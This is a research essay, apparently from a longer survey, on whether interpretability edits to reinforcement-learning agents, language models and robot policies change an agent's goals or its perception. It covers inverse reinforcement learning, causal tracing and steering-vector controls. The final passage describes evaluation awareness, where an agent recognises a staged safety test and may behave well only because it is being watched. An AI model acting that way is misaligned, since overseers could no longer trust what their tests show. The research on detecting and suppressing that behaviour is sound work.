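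Another approach would be to train an agent on a version of Heist in which the order of the keys varies between levels and a sign in the image shows the order. The agent would then have different targets at the same stage of the game. If a particular activation value appeared whenever the green key was the target, whether it came first, second or third, the activation would be tracking the target. If the value depended instead on how many keys the agent had collected, whatever their colours, it would be tracking progress.

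## Why goals and perception are hard to separate

The doubts about the Heist offset, channel 55 and the cheese vector all come from one short argument:

1. How an agent responds to an object depends on how strongly it registers the object and on how much weight the object has in its choice.
2. Different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.
3. So a change in behaviour shows that the combination has changed, but not which part of it.

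The first premise assumes that the agent has two such parts, and some networks may not. The second is a matter of arithmetic.

### Two ways to make a mouse ignore cheese

Imagine a mouse that heads for whichever place has the stronger pull, where

pull = detection × weight

Detection is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the mouse registers an object, and weight is how much the object counts in the mouse's choice. The cheese has a detection of 0.9 and a weight of 10, so its pull is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The top-right corner has a fixed pull of 6, so the mouse goes to the cheese.

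Halving the detection gives a pull of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and halving the weight gives the same pull, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Either edit sends the mouse to the corner. If the pulls are scores in a softmax function, both edits lower the probability of choosing the cheese from 0.95 to 0.18. Testing more mazes doesn't distinguish the two edits. When the cheese is further away and its detection is only 0.7, both give a pull of 3.5, and the two edited mice will make the same choices wherever the researcher puts the cheese.

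Now suppose that in some mazes the cheese is behind glass, where the mouse can't get it, and a bowl of water is out of sight in the passage opposite. The mouse uses the cheese as a landmark to find the water, so the pull of that passage is the detection of the cheese times the weight of water, which is 8.

| Edit | Cheese within reach | Cheese behind glass, water opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 10 = 9, goes to cheese | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, goes to water |
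| Detection of cheese halved | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, goes to corner | 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, goes to corner |
| Weight of cheese halved | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, goes to corner | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, goes to water |

A mouse that has lost interest in cheese still finds the water, and a mouse that barely registers cheese does not.

The second mouse might instead have lost interest in both cheese and water, since weights of 5 and 4 also give pulls of 4.5 and 3.6. The researcher can check this by putting the water in plain view. Explaining each further use of the cheese as a landmark this way would require another coincidence. The test depends on the network using the same cheese detector for eating and navigating. If it has separate detectors, an edit could damage only the one for eating, and the mouse would look indifferent to cheese when it had partly lost the ability to detect it.

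### Blind to buzzsaws or indifferent to them

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues describe their buzzsaw edit as a way "to blind the agent to certain hazards". But an agent that still saw every buzzsaw and no longer avoided them would run into them too. Buzzsaws in CoinRun affect what the agent should do in only one way, so the experiment resembles the mazes without the water.

The comparison with invisible buzzsaws doesn't distinguish blindness from indifference either. A completely indifferent agent would presumably die about as often as one that faced invisible buzzsaws, because buzzsaws wouldn't affect the moves of either agent. We could therefore describe the edit as making the agent 39 percent indifferent to buzzsaws just as well as 39 percent blind to them.

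The location of the edit is one reason to think it blinded the agent rather than changed its preferences. Removing the direction from the layer that locates objects takes the signal away from all later processing, whatever the signal is used for there. An edit to a preference would more naturally leave the signal intact and change how the policy uses it.

The other is what activates the direction. The unedited network once mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, which is a visual error. Removing the direction did not also make enemies more deadly, as it should have if the direction were a general signal to keep away.

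However, a signal specific to buzzsaws could still mean "keep away from this buzzsaw". The researchers had also looked for directions that affect the value estimate, which would favour a signal that already combines the object with its importance. Training an agent on levels where buzzsaws are useful as well as dangerous could separate the two readings. For example, an invisible platform could always hang above each buzzsaw. After the edit, an agent that no longer sees buzzsaws should stop jumping for the platform, while one that sees them but no longer cares about the danger should still use it.

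Even when an agent hasn't been edited, it is hard to tell from a failed level what went wrong. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues examined, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box by accident and landed on an enemy. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on moved below the edge of the image, and the agent didn't move far enough to the right. The first looks like a fault in control and the second like a fault in perception, but both count as uncompleted levels in the statistics.

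### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, also showed how badly behaviour can fail to determine the answer. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem. Let R be the list of rewards for arriving in each state, γ the discount factor, P_π the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. Then π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

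(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted future reward if the agent follows π. The agent's own move must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other move.

Every R that meets this condition is a candidate. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because no move is then better than any other. If a mouse turns right at a fork, towards some cheese, the condition requires only that going right be worth at least as much as going up. The cheese could be worth much more than the corner or only slightly more, or the mouse could not care about cheese at all and dislike something in the upper passage.

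Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in scale and starting point, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as Amin and Singh note. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove this second kind of ambiguity by choosing the environments. If the observer can freely set the results of every action, a small number of environments is enough for any agent whose reward is not constant.

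Researchers who move the coin or the cheese follow the same strategy. But the proof requires the agent to behave optimally in every environment the observer chooses, and an agent that does not detect a coin in an unfamiliar place fails to meet that requirement.

A survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the reward functions that remain possible when the observer sees a single environment. Take the true reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, and assign any number h(s) to each state. The new reward

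r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

produces exactly the same behaviour. Here β is the discount factor and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. The new reward pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and charges it when it leaves, so the bonuses cancel over time. One choice of h would pay the mouse for approaching the top-right corner. The two rewards are indistinguishable as long as the environment works in the same way, but they can lead to different behaviour once p changes.

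So far the observer has known what the agent believes about the effects of its actions. An observer who must infer those beliefs too has far more to work out. Rawat and Rust count S(A − 1) independent numbers in a policy for S states and A actions, but 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs together. For a maze with 100 squares and four moves, the observer must infer 40,301 unknowns from 300 numbers, and 40,000 of those unknowns describe beliefs.

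Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, have a more encouraging result for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, and so choose by a softmax function. An observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it pursue the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The result applies to an agent that understands its environments, but not to one that may be misperceiving them.

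### Any goal fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its faults, including false beliefs, so an inability to see cheese would be part of the planner. A mouse that walks past its cheese could have a reward for reaching cheese and a planner that cannot detect it, or a reward for reaching the corner and a planner that works well.

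Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward can also reproduce whatever the agent does in each of them.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations do very well by this measure. Applied to the mouse, they are:

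- The mouse has no goal (its reward is zero everywhere), and its planner is a fixed list of the moves it makes.
- The mouse gets a reward of 1 for every move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the largest immediate reward. It is perfectly rational, and its goal is to do exactly what it does.
- The mouse gets −1 for every move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the smallest immediate reward. It is as irrational as it could be.

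The three absurd explanations are simple because any correct explanation also gives the policy, which comes from running the planner on the reward. A short piece of extra code then turns the policy into any of the three. If the true explanation takes 10,000 bits and the extra code takes 200, each absurd one takes at most 10,200.

A similar trick reverses the goal. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and takes only a few more bits to describe. Simplicity therefore does little to distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese competently from one that wants to avoid cheese and chooses wrongly every time.

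These results hold for programming languages in which the extra code is short. Someone could invent a language that writes the true explanation as a single symbol, but that would be cheating. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons concern people, since a sensible account of a person has to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A small maze network may have no such intricacies, so its sensible explanation could be about as short as the absurd ones. Simplicity would then give no reason to reject the sensible explanation or to prefer it.

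Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are plausible or what behaviour is roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They call these normative assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Experiments can partly settle how much an observer has to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and did not want to miss the deadline, but an observer who models mistakes as random noise can't infer this.

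Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a grid world and its rewards as input and outputs a policy. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner with an arbitrary new rule for each environment, but it still allows the explanation that reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks.

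Tests of the method used simulated agents with known faults, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. Learning the planner sometimes recovered the rewards better than assuming the wrong fault did. But replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network introduced errors that outweighed this gain.

Knowing the reward can make beliefs much easier to infer. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances. The researchers could safely assume that a player wants to win the game, and they also limited the forms that the beliefs could take.

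If a trained agent's goal may have misgeneralized, treating the training reward as its goal assumes the answer. For example, if we assume that the CoinRun agent pursues the coin, then when it runs past one, we can only conclude that it failed to register the coin or could not reach it.

Other methods estimate people's beliefs by assuming that they act sensibly given what they believe. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats a person's poor choices as nearly optimal for someone with mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the environment, and a study with 12 participants found that this modelled their intentions more accurately. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers a simulated forager's internal model from its choices, and could also detect a superstition, such as the belief that two independent food sources are linked.

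The closest parallel to the mouse's detection and weight comes from research on human perception. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* models people who follow a moving target with a cursor. From their movements, it separately estimates how uncertain they are about the target's position and how much they mind the effort of moving. Someone who follows the target loosely might be seeing it poorly or saving effort. The model can attempt to separate these explanations because it specifies how each should affect the movements over time, whereas the mouse's detection and weight affect its choices only through their product.

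The estimates from all these methods are only as accurate as the connection they assume between goals, beliefs and actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse mathematically what happens when that assumption is wrong, and they regard the real connection in people as practically impossible to capture in a simple model. Trained networks need not be any more rational than people. The maze agent, for example, appears to respond to straight-line distance.

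### The lower network or the upper network

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the agent's policy. Someone with the network's weights can also check how the network turns an image into a move. The CoinRun experiments are a good place to do this, because Jacob Hilton raised this question about them.

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of that research, used the tools from the buzzsaw experiment to measure how much the coin contributed to the value estimate. The coin raised the estimate when it was in its usual place at the end of the level, but generally not when it was elsewhere. In a comment on the post, Hilton gave two possible reasons. The coin direction might be less active, which would be a change in the "bottom" of the network, the layers between the image and the coin signal. Or it might be just as active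 but have less influence on the value, a change in the "top". He thought it was probably a mixture.

Attribution cannot distinguish a change in goals from a change in perception because it multiplies an activation by an average gradient. Suppose the coin has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.15, giving an attribution of 0.30. If the attribution falls to 0.06, the activation could have dropped to 0.4, or the gradient to 0.03. Recording the two factors separately would be a simple first check, but a swap would be more convincing because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

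The researcher needs pairs of images with the coin at the same position on the screen, one with the coin beside the end wall and one with it in the middle of a level. The position has to match because the fully connected layers at the top of the network have separate weights for every position. Let v be the coin direction, found on ordinary levels, and let b and a be the activations at the coin's position in the ordinary image and the moved-coin image. The swap is

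a′ = a + ((b · v − a · v) / ‖v‖²) v

which gives the moved coin the signal strength of an ordinary coin and leaves everything else in the layer alone. If v were a single channel, this would simply copy that channel's value. The researcher then measures the network's response to the coin, which is the difference between its output with the coin signal present and with the signal removed.

| Measurement | If the lower network is at fault | If the upper network is at fault |
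|---|---|---|
| Coin signal in the moved-coin image | Weak | Normal |
| Moved-coin image with the ordinary coin signal | Response returns | Still little response |
| Moved-coin image with the ordinary surroundings but its own coin signal | Still little response | Response returns |
| Ordinary image with the moved-coin signal | Response mostly disappears | Response hardly changes |

Swapping the surroundings, in the third row, means replacing everything in the layer except the coin signal. Without this swap, the only evidence for a fault in the upper network would be edits that had no effect, which can happen for many reasons. If there were a mixture of faults, both swaps would partly restore the response. Swapping a random direction of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the output.

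Hilton noted that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted speed squares. A weak coin signal in the images might therefore be a reaction to the missing squares. Moving the coin within the original game would remove this problem.

The researcher should also measure the policy's response, not just the value function's. Heading right was enough in training, so the policy may never have used the coin signal. Removing the signal on ordinary levels would show whether it did. If the agent's moves stay the same, the policy was not using the signal, so moving the coin cannot have disrupted that use.

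A fault in the lower network would be a fault of perception, but one in the upper network would be harder to classify, because those layers must also turn a destination into jumps and steps. The agent might detect the coin and value it, yet still be unable to work out how to reach it. Hilton had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. That description concerns the outcome the agent brings about, so it could be true wherever in the network the fault lies.

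### The villager under the leaves

In one case, the best explanation for what looked like a disturbing goal was a mistake about an object. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on the task of making a diamond pickaxe. It starts nearly every episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

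Vision networks often recognise objects by incidental features, which the researchers compare to male jewel beetles mistaking brown beer bottles for females. They wondered whether VPT would mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves, but it stopped when they ran away. So the researchers fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

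The circumstances suggest that the agent attacked the villager because it mistook it for a tree, although the attacks alone could also be explained by a goal of killing villagers. The researchers produced the attack by keeping the villager still and placing it in the surroundings of a tree trunk. In one recorded episode, the agent punched for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, as it would with a real tree. Jucys and colleagues write that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree, yet they classify the case as goal misgeneralization. The label fits the behaviour, which is competent and unintended, but by their own account the agent was still pursuing wood.

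They also tried preventing the agent from attacking unless it gave the attack a probability of at least 99 percent. That probability is often above 99.99 percent when the agent faces a real tree. With the threshold in place, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The villager evidently produced a weaker tendency to attack than a tree does, as expected if it were a poor match for a trunk. However, the agent could have been less confident for other reasons, and the experiment was preliminary.

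The evidence does not include an edit inside the network. The perceptual explanation would be much more secure if researchers found a signal for tree trunks, showed that the villager activates it, and stopped the attack by removing that signal. A villager standing equally still without any leaves would be a simpler control.

When researchers gave the VPT agent enough logs for a crafting table, it picked them up in the menu, dropped them and went off to chop trees, as if it valued chopping for its own sake. This didn't happen again for more than 500 episodes, so a single run can suggest a goal that the agent hardly ever acts on.

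The other observation is that editing the network made a meaningful difference only when the agent was undecided about attacking. The test set each of 8,192 outputs in the network's attention layers to zero, one at a time, for every frame of an episode, and the edits did nothing when the probability of attacking was near 0 or 100 percent. A swap in CoinRun could likewise fail because the agent was already certain to run right, so the images should include moments when it is undecided.

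### Whether there is a division to find

All these tests look for two parts, one that registers an object and one that decides how much it matters. Training does not directly favour having these two parts, because it adjusts the network's parameters only according to the results of the agent's moves. The mouse's network could compute the cheese's pull of 9 directly from the pixels, without a detection of 0.9 or a weight of 10. Halving the pull would then send the mouse to the corner, but there would be no fact about whether the edit had made it blind to the cheese or indifferent to it.

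Some theories of choice do without a separate reward too. *The anatomy of choice* treats decisions as a form of inference, in which an agent has prior beliefs about the states it should occupy. It selects the policy that minimises the divergence between the states it can reach, with probabilities q(s), and the states it believes it should be in, with probabilities m(s):

D = Σ q(s) log(q(s) / m(s))

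Suppose the mouse believes it should be at the cheese with probability 0.8 and in the corner with probability 0.2. Going right leads to the cheese with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the corner, and going up swaps these probabilities. D is then 0.04 for right and 1.15 for up, so the mouse goes right.

Everything in this calculation is a belief, but some beliefs are about where the mouse should be and others are about where its moves lead. If an edit swaps the 0.8 and the 0.2, the mouse goes up because it has a different idea of where it should be. If an edit instead swaps its beliefs about where the two moves lead, the mouse also goes up, and the values of D are the same as after the first edit. Most people would call the first a change of goal and the second a factual mistake. So the theory removes reward as a separate quantity but still distinguishes goals from factual beliefs, and we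 still can't tell from the mouse's behaviour at this fork which of them the edit changed.

Goals and perception seem harder to separate in real networks. In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues found that the layers after the object detectors seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations that were hard to decipher. The Heist network's shared channels and Grietzer's description of the cheese channels as "perceptual gates" also suggest that the two roles can overlap. A network may therefore represent its surroundings recognisably at one layer but less clearly a layer or two later.

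It makes sense to treat the division between goals and perception as a matter of degree, and to define it by what edits can do. A network has a separate perception of cheese to the extent that one edit can change everything the agent uses the cheese for, while another can change a single use without affecting the others. By this definition, the mouse with the landmark has the division, but a network that computes only the pull does not.

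The maze agent always had to reach the cheese and the CoinRun agent always had to avoid buzzsaws, so neither had much to gain from computing where an object was separately from how to respond to it. An agent that must fetch a key in some episodes and avoid it in others has more to gain from this separation. But with only a few objects and tasks, even that agent could learn each combination of object and task as a separate habit.

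## What a successful edit proves

Setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sends the mouse to a square that the researchers chose. This shows that the channel can affect where the mouse goes. Two further claims each need their own evidence: that the channel helps to steer the unedited mouse, and that it represents what its label describes, the position of the cheese.

### Three claims and their controls

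| Claim | In the maze network | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The component can affect the behaviour | Some edit to channel 55 redirects the mouse | Random edits of equal size do not have the same effect |
| It normally does affect the behaviour | Channel 55 helps to steer the unedited mouse | Values from the component's normal range change the behaviour, or removing the component does |
| It means what its label says | Channel 55 marks the cheese | The edit changes whatever depends on the cheese's position and little else, and edits in both directions do what the label predicts |

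Random edits are useful controls because almost any disturbance can sometimes produce the behaviour a researcher is looking for, as random vectors did in Sokoban. A random edit should be applied to the same activations as the real one. The random numbers used as a control for the cheese vector may not have been.

Resampling is a convenient way to keep values within their normal range, because the network has already produced each one on another input. Removing a component is informative if the behaviour changes, but less so if it doesn't, because other components may do the same job.

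To test a label, a researcher also has to measure what else the edit changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

In CoinRun, removing the buzzsaw direction raised the death rate from buzzsaws by 12.39 percentage points and changed the rates for the other three categories by 0, 0.04 and 0.03 points, which gives a specificity of 12.39/12.46, or 0.99. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies gives a lower specificity of 4.53/5.40, or 0.84, because right-moving enemies also killed the agent more often. But the score depends on which control behaviours the researcher includes. None of the four categories involves using a buzzsaw, so even a perfect score could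 not show whether the agent was blind to buzzsaws or indifferent to them.

Editing in both directions is useful because different labels can predict different effects for each direction. The cheese vector, for example, mostly worked in only one direction, which favoured a perceptual reading of it.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour in a language model systematically changes others, and that how much a behaviour changes depends largely on that behaviour, not on which one the researchers meant to steer. If a behaviour shifts easily under many edits, its shift is therefore poor evidence that any one of those edits is labelled correctly.

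Researchers can also mislead themselves by adjusting an edit until it works. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) guards against this by choosing the layer and strength that change the target behaviour most without exceeding a set limit on lost ability, then fixing both before testing the edit on new data. The usable range depended on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model.

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

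Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best way to change a fact in a model is to edit the component that stores it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a form of resampling called causal tracing. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the undisturbed run into a few neighbouring layers of the noisy run and see how much of the probability returns:

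tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, so those layers carried enough information to restore half of the probability the noise removed.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If editing worked best where a fact was stored, edits should have been more successful at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

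The edits worked at almost every layer tested. On a scale where 100 percent is the largest possible change, they averaged 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other layer except the last. An edit could succeed without overwriting the stored fact, by adding a stronger signal for the new answer somewhere on the way to the output. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, success became related to the tracing effect, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

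Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even a comparison with random components can mislead. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, as the ones that represent truthfulness. Adding steering vectors to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch first repeated this with randomly chosen heads, which worked much worse. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that the original 16 heads represent truthfulness.

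They then used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these stronger edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective alone, though none of the five had scored well on the probes. The original steering vectors had probably favoured the chosen heads because the vectors and the choice of heads both came from statistics of the same activations.

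This demanding test mainly concerns what a component can do. A trained edit can add new information instead of using what is already there, so its success at a random or chosen head doesn't show that the head normally has anything to do with truthfulness.

Nobody has reported a test like this in the maze network. A researcher could search for the best edit in channels that don't track the cheese and see whether it steers the mouse as well as editing channel 55 does. If it did, being able to retarget the mouse would no longer be a reason to think channel 55 is special. The resampling results would still stand, because they used values the network had produced itself and depended on where the cheese was.

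### Changing a state or pushing the output

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ask whether an edit changes the state that later steps use or only pushes the output towards a particular answer. The two kinds of edit can look the same at first but lead to different results later. Suppose a program has counted to 5 and an edit changes the count to 7. Adding 2 next then gives 9, while subtracting 1 instead gives 6. An edit that only pushes the output towards 9 gives 9 after either instruction.

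The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters on a similar task. The models read a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. One part of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the models' internal representation of this part without changing the written text. The models then applied the next move to the edited state 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent after random edits with the same number of dimensions.

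When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the model's next state changed accordingly. They also copied in activations from a run in which the same edited state had led to a different next state. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move 80 percent of the time and repeated the other run's outcome 20 percent of the time. The edit had therefore changed a state that the model then used.

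Channel 55 does fairly well by this standard. The same mark can make the mouse go right in one corridor and up in the next, so the edit isn't simply making one action more likely.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a common type of steering vector for language models. To make one for translation, researchers give the model prompts with correct pairs of English and Spanish words and average the outputs of the attention heads that help most. They then add the vector to a run with mismatched pairs (dog with *gato*, cat with *perro*) and check whether the model translates the next word correctly. Shih and colleagues tested translation in a Llama model and changing present-tense verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model.

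If the vector recreates the model's normal state during the task, copying the activations from a run with correct pairs should work at least as well, and a vector the same size as the natural difference between the two runs should also work. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the improvement from copying the correct activations at the tested layer and every later one.

| Edit to the run with mismatched pairs | Qwen | Llama |
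|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activations at the tested layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Only the full-strength vector had much effect, and it was 77 times the size of the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. So it did not recreate the activations the model normally has at that layer when it performs the task.

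The size of an edit matters for any claim that it has given an agent a new goal. Suppose a vector 77 times the natural difference sends an agent to the green key instead of the blue one. An unedited agent pursuing the green key might have quite different activations. The edit could be overpowering the later layers and happen to favour moves towards the green key, and it might stop working when the agent has to open a lock or take a detour. A better test would measure how the activations differ when the agent pursues each key from the same position, then apply an edit of that size. The offset that sent the Heist agent to the green key needs this comparison.

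The value of 5.5 in channel 55 was also far outside the normal range, so the evidence that the cheese-tracking channels steer the unedited mouse comes from resampling instead.

Shih and colleagues also compared the full-strength vectors with others of equal size. In Llama, none of the four comparison vectors had an effect above 0.085. In Qwen, a random vector had an effect of 0.175, well below the 0.544 of the vector made for the task. But three non-random vectors, including one made for another task, had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. With only a random control, the Qwen vector would have wrongly appeared specific to its task.

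A further test added the vector and subtracted it again at a later layer. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the effect, so the vector had not quickly switched the model into a self-sustaining state. These results come from models and tasks where steering was already known to work, with edits only at the last position in the prompt. The model's normal state for the task may be spread over several positions or layers, and copying a single piece of it would then fail even though the state exists.

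### Robot policies that learned by imitation

Several studies from 2026 edit the policies of simulated robots. Most of these policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so there is no training reward to compare their behaviour with. A preference for one object may simply be a habit copied from the demonstrations.

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies trained on demonstrations, repeating each starting scene with a different instruction for each object the robot could pick up. The ten policies suited to the test followed every instruction in only 3.9 percent of 1,000 starting scenes, while choosing at random would have achieved 16 percent. In 68 percent of the scenes, they moved the same object whatever the instruction. In three of the training tasks, the preferred object was the one handled first in the demonstrations.

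Li and colleagues point out that when a policy moves the wrong object, the error does not show whether it misperceived the objects or disregarded the instruction. A lack of skill is a less likely explanation. In three scenes with ten starting states each, one policy never followed every instruction from the same starting state. When a separate AI agent selected the target for it, it followed every instruction from seven, six and three of the ten states.

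They also tried an internal edit on Motus, a policy that predicts a short video of the future together with the robot's movements. They ran Motus twice on the same scene, once with an instruction to pick up the red block and once with an instruction to pick up the blue one. They then copied its representations of the near future from one run into the other. If these representations carry the goal, the arm in the edited run should turn towards the block named in the other run's instruction.

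To measure this, they calculated how far the commanded movements would leave the robot's hands from each block. Suppose that before the edit the nearest hand is 100 mm from the red block and 120 mm from the blue one, and that afterwards the distances are 99 mm and 118 mm. The difference has fallen from 20 mm to 19 mm, so the preference has shifted 1 mm towards the blue block.

| Edit | Change in joint commands (radians) | Shift towards the other goal (mm) | 95% interval (mm) |
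|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction itself | 0.096 | 2.529 | 0.734 to 5.339 |
| Replace the representations of the future | 0.030 | 0.560 | −0.019 to 1.299 |
| Same replacement, scrambled and matched in size | 0.003 | 0.048 | −0.041 to 0.162 |

The replacement changed the joint commands about ten times as much as the scrambled version did, so the content of the representations mattered. However, the edit did not clearly move the robot's preference towards the other goal, because the interval for the shift includes zero. The joint commands alone are a poor guide to whether the preference moved. Replacing representations in a different part of the policy, with the change scaled up to match, altered the commands by 0.080 radians, but the interval for that shift also included zero, running from −1.560 to 4.050 mm.

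This is only weak evidence that the representations carry no goal, because there was usually no different goal to copy. In a related test, Motus touched a block of the same colour under both instructions in 38 of 40 pairs of runs. The predicted videos clearly showed the robot approaching different blocks in only two of the 80 swaps. The policy π0.5 would be a better subject, since it followed both instructions in 29 of 40 pairs. Li and colleagues also did not let the robot carry out the edited movements, so it is unknown which block it would have reached.

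Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered how a robot moved instead of which object it pursued. The robot ran on OpenVLA, another policy trained by imitation. They selected ten units that favour words for directions of movement, such as "up" and "left". Holding these units at a high fixed value could raise the arm, but the strongest fixed edits cut the success rate from about 71 percent to as low as 1.8 percent. In one example, the robot was supposed to put a mug in a microwave but lifted it so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave.

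They then adjusted the strength of the edit at every step:

strength = K₁e + K₂ × (sum of e so far) + K₃ × (change in e since the last step)

Here e is the gap between the desired height and the actual height, and the three K values are constants. The edit weakens as the arm approaches the desired height. The success rate stayed close to that of the unedited policy. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, had success rates of 73.88 percent when steering height and 76.12 percent when steering speed. Its training did not change OpenVLA's weights.

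Feedback makes the edit more useful but weakens it as evidence about the policy. The controller stores the desired height and corrects every error, so it could work with almost any units that tend to raise the arm. Its success shows that the selected units can affect height, but not that the policy normally uses them to choose a height or has any internal target for height.

Other edits help a policy cope with disturbances. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared activations from normal runs with those from runs with a moved camera, a noisy image or a different starting position for the gripper. They reduced the activations to three dimensions and measured how well a flat boundary separated the two groups. The groups separated clearly in the policies Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but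 only weakly in LingBot-VA. Steering worked well on the first two policies and poorly on LingBot-VA, as the difference in separation had predicted. In Cosmos-Policy, an edit with feedback made the robot more successful under all three kinds of disturbance.

It is reasonable to say that the edit repaired the policy's perception of the noisy images, because the task had not changed and the edit moved the activations towards those that a clean image produces. This description fits the gripper less well, because a different starting position also changes which movements the robot has to make.

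LingBot-VA also shows the risk of reading too much into a failed edit. In the ManipScope tests, it followed instructions better than the other policies and picked the right colour in all ten starting states of one scene. The two studies looked at different features, but a policy can evidently respond well to what it sees and still be hard to steer with a simple vector.

### Hiding a test from a language model

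Developers test language-model agents in staged situations where the agent could do something harmful. An agent that recognises the test might behave well for that reason alone. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and some have tried to suppress it inside the model. They aim to change this belief without changing the model's other beliefs or its goals, then see whether the model still behaves well.

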